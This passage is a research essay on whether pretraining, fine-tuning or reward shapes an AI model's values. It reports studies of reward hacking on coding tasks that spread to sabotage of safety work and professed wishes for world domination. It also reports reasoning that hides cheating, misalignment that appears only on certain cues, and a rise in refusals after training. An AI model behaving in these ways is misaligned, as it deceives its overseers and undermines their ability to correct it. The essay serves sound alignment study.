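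An "SFT-only" model therefore had no reinforcement learning itself, but feedback may still have shaped its values. Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has acquired it, for instance through reinforcement learning. The experiments don't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired these two traits, and its developers presumably never meant to reward doubts about the date.

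The same question applies to *Value Drifts*. OpenAI had used human feedback to train the models that wrote the answers in both WildChat and Alpaca, so the neutrality that Llama learned through SFT may have come from another model's preference learning.

Liu and colleagues found that values can pass from one model to another even through data that contain no opinions. They gave teacher models with opposite views 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school maths, then trained smaller student models on each teacher's answers. In every combination of teacher, student and subject, the students' opinions on the survey questions differed in the same direction as their teachers'.

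### Values from pretraining

All these experiments began with models already trained on a great deal of text about politics, ethics and AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied that text in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one example, the model can design its successor to follow the developers' goals or, secretly, its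 own.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the first model's 45 per cent may reflect near-random choices more than a tendency towards misconduct. The drop to 9 per cent is much harder to explain that way, and the similar drop in situations the documents did not cover suggests the model had learned more than a set of answers.

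Tice and colleagues then put every model through the same SFT and DPO, with data based on OLMo 3's. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary pretraining. Preference learning had not erased the difference in starting values. But the safety examples in the SFT and DPO data mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not AI systems that deceive people or seek power, so the data included little that would change these particular choices. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

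### Early or late in pretraining

Adding documents about well-behaved AI only at the end of pretraining would be much cheaper for developers than adding them throughout, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment it worked nearly as well. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time. A model that got them only in the last 1 per cent of its training, and got a tenth as many, did so 15.2 per cent of the time.

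Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written constitution, as a well-behaved assistant might. One three-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then went through SFT on 300,000 conversations written in the assistant's voice.

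The model with early comments followed the constitution more closely and made far fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. It put truthfulness and justice first, while the model with late comments and the models with none put learning and creativity first. The early model's advantage over the late one on risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 when Minder and colleagues increased the model size from 1.7 billion to 3 billion parameters and the training data from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. Late comments were still enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its safety training.

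The findings about timing may differ because the studies used different kinds of text. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems making decisions much like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, and the model had to apply the values to unfamiliar dilemmas. Learning general values from such indirect evidence may take longer.

SFT still mattered a great deal. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts but kept the original answers, which didn't match the assistant in the comments, early training no longer gave a clear benefit on the dilemmas. They see their results as supporting the persona selection model and conclude that later training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they tested only small models and only SFT, not preference learning or reinforcement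 learning. The abortion results in *Value Drifts* don't show whether later training can install new values either, since ordinary web text contains plenty of arguments on both sides for DPO to bring out.

### Whether early values survive later training

When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them followed the constitution less well, though those with early comments still followed it better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented this decline. The researchers did not test whether the values would persist through reinforcement learning.

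In another experiment, values added late disappeared much sooner. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a copy trained on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. After further training on 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction data, the two models scored 48 and 42 per cent, and after 5,000 examples both scored 52 per cent.

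The first comparison was uneven because the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant training tokens as the answers did. The second copy's score also rose during training unrelated to animals, so the test must partly measure skill at answering questions. In a separate run that began from the base model, SFT greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to keep the model close to where it began.

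In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to break the effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a set of rules called the Charter or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on assignments where they conflicted. Models trained on documents about Charter-following dispatchers followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and models trained on documents about profit-driven dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

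This shows that earlier documents can determine which of two motives a model learns from ambiguous examples. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the other motive, the first figure fell to 13 per cent and the second to 46 per cent. In ordinary conversation, the altered Charter model still described the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who had only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

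The documents also had limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. When those examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model whose training had not included the Charter. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. The setting is artificial, and most results come from a single run, but few developers could guarantee that their later training data contain no conflicting examples.

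Developers have reported different results with reinforcement learning. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when a model later learned to reason, while researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of their documents could survive later reinforcement learning.

In their own test, Baines and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B and the ambiguous assignments. With SFT, reading the Charter made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and even the model that had read the Charter usually chose the cheapest crew. This seems to conflict with the compassion result, but that experiment rewarded general helpfulness, which probably had little to do with animals. Here the reward depended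 on the same choices over which the two motives conflicted. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

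## Whether reward can give a model new values

Most experiments on when values form use values that appeared in the models' earlier training text, so they can't show whether reward could give a model a value it didn't already have. The answer depends partly on what counts as a new value.

### Three meanings of a new value

In the weakest sense, a model gains a new value when a disposition it already had becomes dominant. Suppose a model invents a medical trial and, when asked about it, admits the mistake 2 per cent of the time and otherwise defends the citation. If training raises the rate of admissions to 95 per cent, users get a very different assistant, but the old model could already give the same answers. This is sharpening applied to values, and DPO had this kind of effect on Llama's stance on abortion.

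In a stronger sense, gaining a new value requires a model to change how it weighs considerations it already understands. A model may recognise both that a user is in a hurry and that a step can't be undone, but usually give more weight to the hurry. Training on questions about medicines might teach it to give more weight to irreversible harm. If it then advised a warehouse manager to delay a risky update to the robots' software, it would have learned more than a set of cautious replies about medicines.

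In the strongest sense, giving a model a new value means getting it to care about something it had no concept of. If its pretraining text never mentioned privacy, or anything from which it could work out the idea, the model would have to learn both the concept and the concern from rewards.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model, proposed in February 2026, implies that feedback mostly produces new values in the weakest sense. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that a network must simulate the people and fictional characters in text to predict it well. The assistant that users talk to is another such character, and post-training refines it "roughly within the space of existing personas".

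The idea has a simple Bayesian form. If the network gives character $i$ a weight $p_i$ before training, then after training on a set of examples $D$ the weight becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \Pr(D \mid i)}{\sum_j p_j \Pr(D \mid j)}$$

where $\Pr(D \mid i)$ is the probability that character $i$ would behave as the examples show. Suppose there are only two characters. A candid one has a weight of 2 per cent and admits to an invented citation 90 per cent of the time, while a bluffer has the other 98 per cent and admits to it 10 per cent of the time. Each example of an admission multiplies the odds of the candid character by nine, so three examples raise its weight to 94 per cent.

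Now suppose a user asks whether some code passes its tests. The candid character tells the truth 80 per cent of the time and the bluffer 5 per cent. The model's honesty about code therefore rises from 6.5 to 75 per cent, although no training example mentioned code. Its honesty can't exceed 80 per cent, however many examples the developers add, because selection changes only the mix of characters. If the model became more honest than any of its characters, training would have done more than select among them. This limit is hard to test because nobody can list the characters in a real network.

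The main evidence for the theory is that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. On this theory, the cheating was evidence that the assistant was a malicious character. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, Claude no longer expressed a desire for world domination, since cheating on request is not a sign of malice. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

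*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) provides further evidence. It identified a direction in GPT-4o's internal representations that becomes active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this direction makes the model misbehave across many tasks.

One objection is that the theory might have explained the opposite results equally well. Betley and colleagues first found broad misalignment in models they had trained to write insecure code. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so one could have predicted a careless assistant instead of a malicious one. Defenders reply that the training examples inserted security holes for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than carelessness. The bird-name results are harder to dismiss, but predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than either result.

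Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but has two doubts. The first is that the theory may be incomplete, because post-training might also give a model goals that belong to no character. In one test, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan for mass poisoning. Claude wrote the result that led to the harmless problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability in tests like this. Post-training had evidently affected more than the assistant's own replies, though the assistant's traits may just have carried over into other text.

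The second doubt is whether the theory will remain accurate. Networks learn to simulate characters in pretraining, but longer and more intensive post-training might make them less like any of those characters.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour generalises as broadly as bad behaviour. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote the grading criteria and the conversations, which tested these traits in twelve domains, such as medicine, law and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, for a VIP visit. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet's software just for appearances.

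The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with a control trained on the standard mixture using the same amount of compute. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the model trained with the conversations scored 0.607 on average, against 0.406 for the control. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

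In a stricter test of generalisation, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The conversations were not enough without rewards for the traits. Another run used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and it did not significantly improve any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven.

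Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the control. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on questions that neither had refused, and found an average gain of 0.110 over 20 evaluations. But seven of those evaluations tested the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.061, and the gain was close to zero on the tests for scheming and for deception in written reasoning. Refusals may explain most of the progress on those two tests. They can't explain the drop in cheating on the programming tasks, because the model refused less often than the control there.

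### What the starting model already had

We can't tell whether these rewards created values or selected existing ones without knowing what the model was like beforehand. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name their starting model, and say only that both runs began from "the same prior". That model could have been anything from a lightly fine-tuned base model to an assistant with extensive safety training.

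The results indirectly suggest that answers meeting some of the criteria were not rare, since the control scored 0.264 on openness to correction and 0.371 on truthfulness without any rewards aimed at those traits. A language model also wrote the conversations and the grading criteria, so the relevant concepts were available from ordinary training. The experiment therefore can't have produced a new value in the strongest sense.

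Choosing between the other two senses is harder. When a model learns from health conversations and then cheats less at programming, it looks like a new weighing that carries over to unfamiliar cases. But training could equally have made the candid character from the earlier example more likely to appear. Jagadeesh and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, selection. They suggest that a model may learn personas in pretraining, a little SFT may bring one out superficially, and reinforcement learning may then entrench it.

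Jagadeesh and colleagues used 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations to check whether models that did well on one alignment test also did well on others, as they should if a single good character were behind all the improvements. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but above chance. The largest common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent in shuffled data. Good behaviour seems to have some common source, but most of the variation between models comes from elsewhere.

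The evidence for entrenchment is also mixed. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model trained with the trait rewards lost 0.08 on a general misalignment test, while a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning lost 0.36. The comparison did not include the control, so it does not rule out that any long run of reinforcement learning would have had the same protective effect.

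### Misconduct that nobody rewarded

Rewards can also give a model values its developers never intended. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) also reported that narrow rewards led to broad misalignment.

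*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the same effect when it rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers. Models trained only to be helpful became substantially more misaligned than models that had also had safety training. The corresponding SFT experiments did not show this pattern. The proposed explanation is that the initial model's behaviour matters more when training uses the model's own samples. A model with safety training would seldom write malicious answers, so reinforcement learning would have few to reinforce.

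*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* applied reinforcement learning to eleven models in three environments and found that previous safety training reduced harmful behaviour in some settings and increased it in others. Larger models were also safer in some environments and more harmful in others.

Cheating doesn't always lead to general misconduct either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat, but serious misalignment appeared in only some of the tests, and was more common without a KL penalty. With the penalty, models learned to cheat while still describing an honest attempt at the problem in their written reasoning.

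*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat often without becoming broadly misaligned. They were trained with reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on documents about cheating. Such documents may therefore have helped link cheating with other misconduct in Anthropic's experiment, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

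### The case for selection

The breadth of these changes is the best argument that rewards select values the model already learned in pretraining. A grade for a coding task contains no information about world domination. If rewarding one leads to the other, the network must have already associated them, and stories about rogue AI are an obvious source of that association. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's health conversations, whose grades contained nothing about programming.

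Training a model to express certain tastes can have similar effects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the usual tests, although the training data contained no misconduct. Further tests suggested that the cause was the unpopularity of the tastes. The training was SFT, not reinforcement learning, but it is hard to see how the model could have come to link odd tastes with malice except through the way people write about characters who have them.

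Training may also favor a general change of character over a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave in the narrow setting alone, but only with an extra KL term in the loss. General misalignment fitted the training data better, was more robust to perturbation and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. If general goodness has the same advantages, a few thousand graded answers could be enough to bring it out.

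Reward cannot reinforce a value that never appears in a model's samples, which would explain why GRPO could not rebalance some of Liu and colleagues' partisan models.

### The case for creation

People who think that reward can create values can accept nearly all of this evidence. It shows that pretraining affects how a reward generalises, but not that the resulting value was there before. Christiano and colleagues' robot had no pretrained behaviours to select from, yet it learned to backflip through many small improvements. Graded feedback could change how a model weighs considerations in the same way.

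Suppose a model gives irreversible harm a tenth as much weight as convenience, with some variation between samples. A grader prefers the replies that give harm slightly more weight. After an update, the model's replies give harm more weight on average, and the grader can again prefer the more careful ones. Each update reinforces only what the current policy already writes, but enough rounds could produce a balance between caution and convenience that no person or fictional character in the pretraining text had.

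A defender of selection might answer that the network could always represent such a character by combining traits of familiar ones. But if every possible combination counts as already present, selection can explain any result. The strictest definition of a new ability had a similar fault. The selection view is testable only if its defenders specify which characters a model can already simulate.

A model that cheats for reward may be acting on a motive that belongs to no character. Owain Evans, a co-author of the original work on emergent misalignment, guesses that most sophisticated behaviour by current models works through personas, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. But he allows that reward hacking may reflect a drive to maximise reward that is not fully integrated into the assistant's character.

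For present language models, the idea that reward selects among existing values explains more of the published results, especially the breadth of the changes, than the idea that it creates new ones. The evidence doesn't show that selection is the only process, because every experiment began with a network already trained on text about the values in question.

### Removing a value before rewarding it

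A decisive experiment would remove a value from the pretraining text, then reward behaviour that expresses it. Tice and colleagues came closest when they pretrained a model without most discussion of AI. They used a list of blocked terms to flag 9.3 per cent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining, and replaced them with others from the same collection. But the filter left in writing about honesty and loyalty among humans, and the later training didn't reward a value that the filter had removed.

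Researchers would need a value narrow enough to filter out of the training text. One candidate is giving priority to whoever has said least. They would remove passages in which anyone acts on this idea or recommends it, such as a teacher who calls on quiet pupils first. They would keep passages about silence, fairness and taking turns, so that the model still understood the concepts involved. They could check its understanding by stating the rule in a prompt and asking the model to apply it.

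A second model would have the same pretraining but without the filter. Both models would then need SFT that contains no trace of the value. The researchers couldn't safely use another assistant to write the examples, because Liu and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's opinions even from answers to maths questions.

Next, the researchers would train both models with reinforcement learning on conversations about meetings, giving higher rewards to replies that favour the quietest person. The grader would return only a number, since the model could learn the value from an explanation in written criticism. The researchers would also train copies of both models on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness, as in OpenAI's control. Finally, they would test all the models on unrelated decisions, such as how a family should divide heirlooms.

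| Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the quietest person in meetings and elsewhere | The same | Reward can create a general value |
| Favours the quietest person in meetings only | Does so elsewhere too | Reward selects a general value learned in pretraining |
| Does not learn to favour the quietest person | Does so in meetings and elsewhere | Unclear |

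The last outcome would be unclear because the filtered model might never have sampled a reply worth rewarding. To find out, the researchers could show another copy a few demonstrations, all set in meetings, and repeat the reinforcement learning. If that copy then applied the value to heirlooms, the first copy failed because it had not sampled suitable replies to reward.

A successful result would also need checking, because some examples might have slipped through the filter, or the model might have built the value from related ones, such as concern for shy people. Repeating the experiment with filters that remove more related text would show how much of that text the model needs. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. At $2 an hour, two such runs would cost around $80,000, and each wider filter would require another run.

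This design tests whether reward can teach a model to weigh familiar considerations in a new way. Testing whether reward can make a model value something completely unfamiliar would also require removing that concept from the training data, along with everything from which the model could infer it. That may be practical only with small models trained on invented worlds, and the result might not apply to large ones.

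### What developers can expect from feedback

If reward mainly selects among characters a model can already produce, developers can correct the model with little feedback as long as the right character is among them. Feedback in one domain should then improve others, as OpenAI found with health. Where the right character is missing or rare, developers would do better to add training documents like Tice and colleagues' before collecting more feedback. They would also have to consider what each rewarded answer implies about the assistant, because rewarding a small deception could make a generally deceptive character more likely.

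Selection also cannot distinguish between characters that give the same answers in training. Suppose that one character is honest everywhere and another is honest only in situations that resemble the corrective training. Both would answer every corrective example the same way, so by the Bayesian formula the training leaves the odds between them unchanged. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave a model with emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. Qureshi's summary lists three remedies that Evans tested: diluting the bad data with good data, corrective fine-tuning, and prompts that give an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. A developer who tested such a model without the cue would conclude that the correction had worked.

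If reward can create values, feedback could give a model values it did not learn in pretraining, including attitudes that few people or fictional characters have ever needed, such as comfort with being switched off. But it could also create values that nobody wanted and that resemble nothing in human writing. Developers then could not reliably predict the model's behavior in new situations by asking what sort of person would act as it does, and they would have to rely more on testing it in situations unlike those they had rewarded.
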